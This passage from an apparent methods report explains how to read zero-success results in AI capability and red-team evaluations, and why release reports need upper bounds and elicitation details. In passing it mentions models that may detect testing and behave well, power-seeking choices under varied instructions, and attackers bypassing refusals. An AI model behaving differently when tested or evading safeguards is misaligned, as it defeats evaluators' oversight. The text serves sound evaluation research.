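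The method also gives a much lower upper limit when the agent fails every run at every milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses one such result, from Phuong and colleagues' "Implement paper" task, in which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Phuong and colleagues put a uniform prior on each milestone's success rate and reported a 97.5% upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the probability of completing the task in one attempt.

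| Evidence | 97.5% upper limit for one complete attempt |
|---|---|
| 10 failed complete attempts | 31% |
| 40 failed complete attempts | 8.8% |
| 10 failed runs at each of 4 milestones, uniform priors | below 1 in 2,700 |
| 10 failed runs at each of 4 milestones, exact method | 1 in 16,600 |

The gain comes from multiplying the milestones' success rates. If every milestone had a success rate of 8.8%, the agent would fail all 40 runs 2.5% of the time, just as it would fail 40 complete attempts with that success rate. But a complete attempt requires passing all four milestones, which would happen with probability 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Equal rates are the worst case because any other combination that makes 40 failures equally likely has a smaller product.

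Multiplication affects the limit so strongly that an evaluator can lower it without learning anything about the agent. If she splits the same task into ten milestones and sees four failures at each, she still has 40 failures, but the exact limit falls to about 1 in 35 billion. That limit is credible only if the agent must pass all ten milestones and each remains hard after the agent has passed the one before.

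That second condition can easily fail. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which a single hidden factor decides whether every run succeeds. An agent might, for instance, settle on a workable plan 8.8% of the time and then pass all four milestones. Fresh runs at each milestone would succeed 8.8% of the time, and multiplying the four rates would give a success rate of 1 in 16,600 for the whole task. The true rate would be 8.8%, because an agent that passes the first milestone has a workable plan and will pass the rest.

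### Testing the milestone method

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks that models can sometimes solve. They used GPT-4o for most tasks and GPT-3.5 for the easiest. The model made 100 complete attempts at each task. It also made 100 runs at each milestone, which started from states that its own successful runs had produced.

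The complete attempts were graded in two ways. When an attempt needed the right answer at every milestone, in the right order, the success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on only one of the ten tasks. When any attempt with a correct final answer counted, as it would for a user, the success rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the method underestimated the success rate on all seven.

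The method can err because an agent may solve a task without passing the milestones in the planned order. When a task involves fixing several bugs, for example, the agent can often start with any of them. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks in which each part depends on the one before, which favours the method, so they expect larger errors on complicated real tasks.

Only one of their tasks had a success rate near zero. The agent had to edit a program, run it and then edit it again based on the output. The milestone estimate was 0.1%, with an upper limit of 0.3%, but 3 of 100 complete attempts succeeded. A model with a 0.3% success rate would get at least 3 successes in 100 attempts less than 1% of the time. The observed rate was 30 times the estimate, and an error of that size would turn 1 in 2,700 into 1 in 90. One task isn't enough to establish the typical error, but an evaluator who wants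 a cautious limit should not rely on milestones alone.

### Repeated tries and saved progress

An upper limit on the chance of success in one complete attempt may be of little use for judging an agent that can keep trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore calculated how many tries, counting each try at a milestone separately, an agent could make before its chance of finishing the four-milestone task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

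| What a failure costs | Tries allowed before the risk may exceed 1% |
|---|---|
| All progress, so the agent starts again from the first milestone | 185 |
| Only that try, so the agent keeps the milestones it has passed | 10 |

An agent with a success rate of 8.8% at each milestone shows why the difference is so large. If each failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, which remains unlikely even in 185 tries. If it keeps its progress, any four successes are enough, and its chance of finishing is 0.8% after 10 tries, 1.2% after 11 and over 99.9% after 185.

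Which case applies depends on the task. An agent writing software normally keeps the files it has finished, but an intruder may lose all access if the defenders notice. In many tasks, the agent keeps some milestones and loses others.

The number of failed test runs needed to rule out a small risk varies just as much. If an agent gets a million tries at a four-milestone task, showing that the risk of completion is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 1,200 failed test runs when every failure erases all progress, and about 16 million when the agent keeps its progress.

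All these figures assume that the agent's success rate from a prepared state is at least as high as it would be in real use, whatever the agent has done before. Milestone tests don't check this assumption. It fails if, for example, a prepared folder is more confusing than one the agent would have made itself, or if the agent learns from its mistakes over a long campaign. The calculation also excludes shortcuts around a milestone.

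If some attempts pass the first milestone unaided, an evaluator can test part of the assumption by comparing their success rate at the second milestone with that of attempts started from the prepared state. This comparison isn't possible when every run fails at every milestone.

### Help from an expert, scored in bits

Phuong and colleagues also proposed a method called expert best-of-N for tasks that the model can't complete even when they are divided into milestones. At each step, the model writes N possible continuations, and the evaluator sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress.

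The expert's choices then give an estimate of how likely the model was to succeed alone. Picking the continuation in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. A total of b bits corresponds to a success rate of 2⁻ᵇ, so each choice multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)).

| Position of the chosen continuation | Help in bits | Factor in the estimate |
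|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 1/12 |

If the expert picks positions 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2 in a five-step task, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 × 1/6, or 1 in 576.

The table also shows that the estimate is flawed, because every step halves it even when the expert always accepts the model's first suggestion and so gives no real help. After ten easy steps, the estimate for a model that never fails would be 1 in 1,024.

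Højmark and colleagues found this problem when they applied the method to their ten tasks, with three assisted runs per task and 16 continuations per step. The method underestimated the success rate on every task.

| Task | Complete attempts that succeeded | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
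| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Write and reuse a number-sequence program | 76% | 67% | 13.8% |
| Edit a program twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The doubling task has eight milestones, and eight first choices in a row would give an estimate of 1/256, or 0.4%. The estimate therefore appears to reflect little more than the length of the task. Højmark and colleagues also excluded failed assisted runs from the average, because a failure would correspond to an infinite number of bits. Excluding them should have raised the estimates, but they were still far too low.

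A better formula for converting bits to success rates can't solve this. Højmark and colleagues argue that anyone could add trivial steps, such as printing a greeting, to an easy task until it had as many bits as a hard one. The two tasks would still have very different success rates, so no formula could be right for both.

Expert help is still useful if the evaluator doesn't convert it into a probability. A completed assisted run shows that the model can produce every necessary step when someone else chooses among its suggestions. The rank of each chosen suggestion shows where the model needed that help. For example, a report could state that the expert accepted the first suggestion at 18 of 20 steps and needed the ninth and fourteenth suggestions at the other two.

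### Sampling until an answer passes

When attempts take little compute and a program can grade them, an evaluator can sample a very large number of them. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) did this with a method called PassUntil. The model keeps answering a question until r answers pass, and the estimated success rate is r divided by the total number of answers, K. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and usually stopped after 100,000 answers if fewer than r had passed.

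With r = 1, this is the stop-at-first-success rule, which overstates low success rates. With r = 2, the average estimate is still about twice the true rate. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead corrects the overestimate, and is unbiased when there is no cap on the number of answers.

Hu and colleagues tested whether abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large models are already present, very weakly, in small ones. They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and measured success rates of around 1 in 100,000, which ordinary tests would have recorded as zero. These rates rose smoothly with model size N, roughly as exp(−cN^(−α)), where c and α are constants fitted to the data. Hu and colleagues then used the smaller models' scores to predict those of the largest model in each series.

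| Test | Predicted score | Actual score | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs), series 1 | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, series 2 | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, series 2 | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, series 2 | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05% quoted in the paper's abstract is the best of the four, but even an error of 19% is small for a success rate of a quarter of a percent. For questions that the small models almost never answered correctly, Hu and colleagues also used the probability that each model assigned to the reference answer, which can be measured even when no attempt succeeds. This probability doesn't translate directly into a success rate, because a question may have many correct answers, so they estimated the relationship from easier questions.

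The method didn't work on every task. In a set of eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, performance on five rose faster than the formula allows. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models still scored zero after 100,000 answers per question. That result puts the upper bound on the success rate for any one question at 0.003%, but it leaves no point to plot on the curve. Hu and colleagues also excluded tasks that a model can solve by guessing, such as multiple-choice questions.

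PassUntil is much less practical for long agent tasks. In a later AISI test, a typical attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so 100,000 attempts would cost about $17 million. The grader also has to be extremely reliable, because even a few false successes would distort success rates this low.

Forecasts for new models may also fail when nobody has measured how earlier models improved before any succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a later test whose simulated network has stronger defences and no planned route for an attack. Without a planned route, there is no fixed list of steps to count. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

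GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that two newer models succeeded in every attempt they completed: GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with another GPT-6 Astra attempt lost to an infrastructure fault. The one-sided 95% lower bounds on their success rates are 78% and 76%. Mathur doesn't give the number of attempts by Sol, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on its success rate. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so the test was easier than the one AISI made its prediction about.

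### Forecasting rare outputs from their probabilities

A model that never misbehaved in a test of a thousand queries may still misbehave when millions of people use it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method for predicting whether it will. The method uses the probability that a language model assigns to every possible output, including those it doesn't produce. An evaluator can therefore calculate, without sampling a million answers, that a query has, say, a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular harmful sentence.

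Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. The forecast has three steps:

1. Calculate the elicitation probability p for each query in the test.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest values and convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such a query is, fit a straight line and extend it to the number of queries expected in real use.

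The line means that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous 1% of queries have a p of at least 1 in a million, and the most dangerous 0.1% have a p of at least 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or two-thirds of its previous value. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 6.1 and then 4.1. The worst query in 100,000 should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%, compared with 0.01% for the worst in 1,000.

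Even if each query is unlikely to produce a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output over 100,000 queries can be substantial.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, with two Claude models and their base models. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by a factor of about 250.

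The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, which is close enough to be useful. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method, and underestimating is the worse error in a safety test.

The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of danger, because a model can express the same information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searching them for a telling keyword. Their forecasts of the keyword's highest probability for any query were off by a factor of only about 1.5, and were right three-quarters of the time about whether that probability would exceed 50%.

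The same approach worked for a different kind of behaviour. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for a model, such as asking it to act as a sales or medical assistant, and measured how often it chose a power-seeking or self-protective option in multiple-choice questions. When no instructions in the sample had made such an option the more likely choice, the forecast of the highest probability of choosing it was off by 0.14 on average. As they acknowledge, choosing an option in a question is weak evidence of what a model would do in a real situation.

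The forecasts assume that future queries resemble the tested ones. That may be reasonable for ordinary users, but attackers change their approach when an attempt fails. The line also depends on only ten points, and a sample of a few hundred queries may not include any from the most dangerous part of the distribution. Jones and colleagues checked the method only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while a popular model receives billions of queries.

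On agent tasks, an attempt with thousands of actions has no single reference text whose probability would be informative, so the evaluator has to estimate each task's success rate from repeated attempts. If every attempt fails, every estimate is 0, which has no logarithm and can't be plotted. Fitting the line requires the baseline to succeed occasionally on about ten of its tasks, so the evaluator can't fit it when the baseline's result is zero.

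## How do research papers and model release reports treat zeros differently?

A research paper usually reports a zero to show that a benchmark is hard or that a new method beats a baseline. A release report, often called a system card, describes the tests a developer ran before deploying a model. In that report, a zero supports the claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability or has too little of it to matter. Any of these claims could rest on the same score of 0 out of 20, but each needs different additional evidence.

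| Claim | What else could explain the zero | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark is hard | Faulty tasks, or agents with poor tools | People solve the tasks, and well-equipped models still fail |
| The new method beats the baseline | Luck, or a badly tuned baseline | Equal tuning for both, and a test of the difference |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | A rare ability, or weak elicitation | Strong elicitation, and an upper bound below a stated threshold |

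In each case, the zero benefits the people who report it. A benchmark attracts attention if every model fails it, a new method looks better beside a weak baseline, and a developer can release a model that fails tests for dangerous capabilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of what such interests can lead to: AI companies have compared their models with outdated scores from competitors, Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

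A weak set-up can produce a misleading zero even when the evaluator is honest. Suppose a model would solve 30% of tasks with good tools and 1% with poor ones. It would score 0 of 20 in fewer than 1 in 1,000 evaluations with good tools, but in 82% of evaluations with poor ones. An evaluator who is pleased with the zero has little reason to try better tools.

### What recent papers print

*ARC-AGI-3* records an unusual amount about its near-zero scores. Other papers from 2026 give anything from a bare percentage to a detailed account of how each attempt failed.

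*OS-Marathon* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through long, repetitive tasks. An appendix table lists five agents at "0.00%" and people at 82.62%, and the paper attributes the gap to the agents' limits, not to impossible tasks. The human result is good evidence that the tasks are possible, but it doesn't show whether better software would have helped the agents, since people don't depend on that software.

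Percentages also make the zeros hard to compare with the small positive scores. Another agent in the table scored 0.56%, which one success in 180 attempts would give. If the five zeros also came from 180 attempts each, each has an upper bound of 1.7%, three times the score of the agent ranked above them.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests vision with 17 kinds of problem, five items each, and prints every model's score out of five, so readers can see that each zero comes from only five items. GPT-5.5 did best, with 9 of 85 items, and scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds. The upper bound on the success rate for a score of 0 of 5 is 45%, which is too high to show that the model lacks an ability. If GPT-5.5 had its overall success rate of 10.6% on every kind of problem, it would still score zero on about ten of the 17 by chance, so the eleven zeros add almost no information to the overall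 score.

The same paper has two useful controls. Three people averaged 96.1%, so the items are solvable. GPT-5.5 answered 2 of 85 questions correctly without seeing the images, which shows what a model can score by guessing. Claude Fable 5 saw the images and answered 3 of 85 (3.5%) correctly.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) reports counts from 0/25 to 25/25 for 14 models, with each answer key verified by two independent methods. It uses Wilson intervals to show that 25 items are too few to distinguish the seven models that solved 22 to 25. The same caution applies to the two models that scored 0/25. Each has a Wilson interval from 0% to 13.3%, so one could be far better than the other.

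Repeated attempts can show whether a zero means that a model never succeeds or only that it doesn't succeed reliably. *Bank-World* (2026) gives agents eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks and sorts the tasks by how many attempts passed in full.

| Model, in one of the settings | No full pass | One to seven | All eight | Share passed all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 6 | 19 | 0 | 0% |
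| Opus | 8 | 11 | 6 | 24% |

The 0% in the last column measures consistency and could easily give the wrong impression of Gemini, which solved 19 tasks at least once, two more than Opus. These models may even be able to solve the tasks in the first column, because eight failures at a task chosen in advance give an upper bound of 31% on the success rate.

Other papers record partial progress. In *EmbodiedLab* (2026), agents choose and carry out experiments. On the hardest group of tasks, which involve optimisation, four of the seven agents had a 0% success rate. The paper also reports mean attainment, a score for partial progress. It was at most 0.08 for these four agents, compared with 0.55 for the best agent, so their failures were not near misses.

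*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) describes the opposite case. In eight episodes of a sitting task, Google's Gemini 4 Argon found the target in seven, and in seven it came within 20 cm and performed a sit action, but it never succeeded. Anthropic's Fable never succeeded either, but it never found the target. Altogether, five agents came that close and performed the action in 18 episodes without success. The last movement may be hard, but so many near misses are also a reason to check whether any attempt can pass the grader.

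The wording of zero results also matters. Nguyen ran a small coding agent and several modified versions on 263 tasks, with 6 to 31 runs per task, and 59% of the tasks were never solved. He adds that "'Never' is a statement about our runs." He still treats the share of tasks solved at least once, 107 of 263, as the most that any choice among his versions could solve. That limit holds for the recorded runs, but more runs could well raise it.

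### Giving the baseline a fair chance

When a paper compares a new method with a baseline, a zero for the baseline is most likely to mislead if the researchers worked harder on the new method. Suppose they try ten variants of the method on 20 test tasks and report the best one, but run the baseline only once. If all the variants and the baseline have a success rate of 5%, the best variant will solve at least three tasks 54% of the time, and the baseline will solve none 36% of the time. About one such study in five will report a result at least as impressive as "3 of 20 against 0 of 20", even though the method is no better than the baseline.

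Researchers should choose the variant on tasks separate from the evaluation tasks and give the baseline as many prompts, tools and trial runs as the variant. If the baseline is an older published agent, they should also check that they can reproduce one of its known positive scores.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, covers parts of this in the checklist authors must attach to their papers. The 2026 version asks how they chose their systems' settings. It also asks whether the whole project used more computing power than the reported experiments, for example on preliminary or failed runs. An honest answer would reveal the ten variants, but the checklist doesn't ask authors to compare the effort spent on each system.

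The checklist's item on error bars includes the warning about negative error rates mentioned earlier, along with requests that authors explain how they calculated the bars, what they assumed and which source of variation the bars reflect, such as random starting values or the choice of test data. An author who reports "0.0 ± 0.0" over five seeds could meet all these requests by naming the formula and the seeds. The item has no guidance on what to do when every attempt fails.

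Authors may also answer "No" if they give a reason, and the checklist's example is that error bars would take too much computation. That is a fair reason when error bars require training a large model several times, but not for leaving out the upper bound for a zero, since calculating it requires only the number of attempts.

### Zeros in release reports

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) contains a typical example of a zero in a release report. The company's safety framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and lower alert thresholds that give an early warning. In the cybersecurity tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges from an older set and 0 of 13 from a newer one "end-to-end". Google DeepMind concluded that the model had met the alert threshold but not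 reached the critical level, and kept its safeguards in place.

With one attempt per challenge, 0 of 13 gives an upper bound of 20.6% on the success rate. With ten attempts per challenge, the bound on the average success rate for these 13 challenges would be 2.3%, but the worst-case bound for new challenges would still be 20.6%. Neither bound shows whether the model is at the critical level, which depends on how much the model helps human attackers. A model that never completes a challenge alone might still save a skilled attacker weeks of work. Google DeepMind therefore used the zero as only one part of its estimate of how much the model would reduce the cost of an attack.

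Its biology and chemistry tests, by contrast, include multiple-choice questions about knowledge that an attacker would need but that would not be enough to cause harm. A low score on such a test is more reassuring than failure to complete a whole attack, because a model without the necessary knowledge can't supply it to anyone. A high score, though, is weaker evidence of danger than completing a whole attack would be.

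Google DeepMind's policy is also to apply safeguards when the evidence can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level. This is a sensible way to handle a zero with a loose bound, provided the company states how low the bound has to be. Otherwise, two people could disagree about whether 0 of 13 rules anything out.

Some release reports base their conclusions on a comparison with an earlier model. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model did not go beyond the abilities of the company's most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. It also concluded that catastrophic risks from deployment remained low given its current safeguards. A test on which both models score zero could contribute very little to the first conclusion. If both models fail all 20 tasks, the older one could still have a true success rate of 0.1% and the new one a rate of 10%.

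### Elicitation

A release report needs to show that its evaluators made a serious attempt to get the model to succeed. In practice, this means several things:

- testing a version without safeguards, or one trained not to refuse, because attackers may find ways around refusals
- trying several prompts and agent designs, and giving the model the tools that a capable attacker would have
- allowing enough tokens and time, and checking whether performance is still rising at the limit
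- training the model briefly on similar tasks, if attackers could do the same
- running a positive control, such as a reference model known to have the ability

McCaslin and colleagues warn that testing a model with safeguards can make it look less dangerous than it would be if somebody bypassed them. But they also note that models with safeguards sometimes score higher than versions without, perhaps because the training that removes refusals damages other abilities. An evaluator who gets a zero from the version without safeguards should therefore also test the version with safeguards.

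The evaluators may also have tested an earlier version of the model than the one released. Google DeepMind ran its full set of biology and chemistry tests on a similar earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, then ran limited tests on the final version to look for changes. A zero from the earlier version applies to the released model only as far as the limited tests can show that the two are equally capable.

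Public reports have often lacked the details needed to judge the elicitation. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a list of criteria. Two analysts judged most of the tests independently, and the three companies had a chance to object. None of the reports gave full details of elicitation. All three companies had used some form of the same virology test. Only Google DeepMind's report included labelled confidence intervals for it, but that report left out the human experts' scores, which the other two provided.

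Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025, so the average report from that time was probably worse, though newer reports may be better.

The format of a test can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test designed by SecureBio, in a version where the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later used a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier version may have been near its practical ceiling. A test can also hide differences between models when they all score zero.

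### How much evidence a failed attack provides

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence a red-team result of zero provides. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research group of a security vendor, which may have a commercial interest in more demanding tests, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

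AdvBench is a set of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would give no harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a similar set of 313 prompts, 73% of the time. The same formulas apply to the baseline's 20 failures.

Kaur's more original point is that a failed attack is only informative if the attack would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model and failed against a safe one. The strength of the evidence is the probability of failure against a safe model divided by the probability of failure against an unsafe one. If a skilled team's attack works against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failure is nine times as likely when the model is safe (90% versus 10%). The table applies this calculation to Kaur's illustrative figures.

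| Test, with no harmful output | Success if unsafe | Success if safe | Factor in favour of "safe" | Chance that the model is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attack campaign that separates the two well | 90% | 10% | 9 | 10% |
| One attack campaign that separates them badly | 90% | 85% | 1.5 | 40% |
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 1.3 | 44% |

The first two campaigns have the same success rate against unsafe models, so that rate alone isn't enough to judge how much evidence a failure provides. A developer has to estimate the success rates against both unsafe and acceptably safe models. Estimating the first rate requires a positive control, a model known to be unsafe or to have the ability in question. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests succeed against them. The second rate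 is harder to estimate because the evaluator needs a model known to be acceptably safe.

The result for the 520 prompts also depends on what "safe" means. Kaur compares a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 with half that rate, because developers often claim reductions of about that size. If "safe" meant a rate of exactly zero, the same 520 harmless answers would favour it over 1 in 1,000 by a factor of 1.7. The factors for half the rate and for zero are both small, and they shrink as the harm becomes rarer. Even 100,000 prompts without a harmful answer can't halve the odds of the higher rate relative to half that rate once the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000. For such rare harms, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence instead of larger prompt sets.

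Kaur also finds that getting no harmful answers is sometimes stronger evidence than getting exactly one. With 520 prompts, this is true when the higher of the two rates is above roughly 1 in 750. Below that, a single harmful answer is more informative. This fits the difference between papers and release reports. A single unexpected success usually changes a paper's table by one point, but in a release report about a rare catastrophe it may outweigh all the failures as evidence.

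### Testing the independence assumption

The 0.57% and 73% figures are valid only if the prompts are independent. But prompt sets often contain many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others.

If each set consisted of families of ten related prompts, AdvBench would have 52 families and StrongREJECT about 31. The beta-binomial model used earlier for repeated attempts shows how much the figures depend on the correlation within a family.

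| Correlation within a family | Upper bound after 0 of 520 | Chance that 313 prompts miss a rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.82% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 91% |
| 1 | 5.6% | 97% |

So the assumption makes a clean record look stronger than it is, and the error can be nearly tenfold. A common shortcut divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the family size and ρ is the correlation. For a correlation of 0.1, this leaves about 274 effective prompts and gives a bound of 1.1%, higher than the model's 0.82%. Kaur calls the shortcut an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial analysis when clustering matters.

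The 0.57% bound still holds for the average harm rate on these 520 prompts, just as the corresponding bound did for the ten tasks with ten attempts each. The higher figures apply to new families of prompts, which are the relevant case for a release report because attackers will write their own prompts.

Adaptive attacks violate the assumption more seriously. If an expert sends 100 messages and bases each one on the last reply, Kaur counts this as one attempt, not 100. An independent repeat would start again with a different expert or a new random seed, and would use no information from the first attempt. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave well throughout. All 520 answers would then have a common cause, and observing zero failures would give no upper bound on how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

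Even independent prompts may not resemble those that users write. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries were ordinary, though, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks.

### What reporting standards ask for

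Neither kind of document seems to have an agreed convention for reporting a zero. The fullest guidance for release reports is STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version covers only tests of chemical and biological abilities. It also assesses the reporting rather than the evaluation itself, so a poor evaluation can still score well if the developer describes it fully.

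Several of its 28 criteria matter especially for a zero:

- the number of test items, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty
- which version of the model the evaluators tested, and which safeguards were active
- the elicitation methods, in enough detail to judge them
- which results would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability
- which findings would show that the report's conclusion was wrong, and whether the developer fixed them in advance

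The last item is easy to meet when a model scores zero on a test. For example, a developer could write that a single verified success in 59 attempts would have led it to treat the ability as present. But none of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined gave such a concrete condition.

Developers can legitimately leave out some details for security reasons, since a description of a weapons test might help an attacker, but this doesn't justify withholding the number of attempts or the upper bound. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give the sensitive details to an independent organisation, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them.

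STREAM asks for "uncertainty measures" but gives no specific rule for a test with no successes, so a developer might report a standard error of zero. Kaur proposes a more exact template, with the number of harmful outputs, the number of independent trials, the correlation between them, an exact upper bound and the test's success rate against a positive control. The template has more than 20 fields for each type of harm, which is probably too many for a summary table but reasonable for an appendix. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and none with information about correlation.

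A precise count can be ambiguous if the report doesn't state its unit. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2's model card, which reported that four of 328 prompts had led to a harmful response. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 responses could have been harmful, a rate of 0.2% to 1.2%.

Developers also differ in what they test and how thoroughly. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, evaluations vary widely in the strength of the evidence they provide, and developers choose their methods partly according to their resources. Readers can't assume a common standard, which is a good reason for each report to state its number of attempts and elicitation methods.

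### One zero, written up twice

Suppose the 20 failures appear first in a paper about a new coding agent that solved three of the tasks. The researchers tuned both agents equally on separate tasks, and a programmer solved 18 of the 20 test tasks. The paper could report:

> The baseline solved 0 of 20 tasks (95% Wilson interval 0% to 16.1%) and our agent solved 3 of 20 (5.2% to 36.0%), with one attempt per task. We tuned both agents on the same 30 separate tasks with equal computing budgets. An experienced programmer solved 18 of the 20 test tasks. The difference between the agents is not statistically significant (exact McNemar test, p = 0.25).

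Now suppose the 20 tasks are hacking exercises and the model that failed them is about to be released. Before the test, the developer set an alert threshold at a success rate of 10%, which it would have needed 29 failures to rule out. Its report could read:

> The model solved 0 of 20 tasks, with one attempt per task (one-sided 95% exact upper bound 13.9%). We tested a version trained not to refuse, with a budget of 300,000 tokens per attempt. A reference model with the same tools and budget solved 16. The result does not rule out a success rate above our alert threshold of 10%, so we are applying the safeguards we would use for a model that had reached it. The bound covers single attempts at similar tasks. With ten attempts at a task, the chance of at least one success could be as high as 78%.
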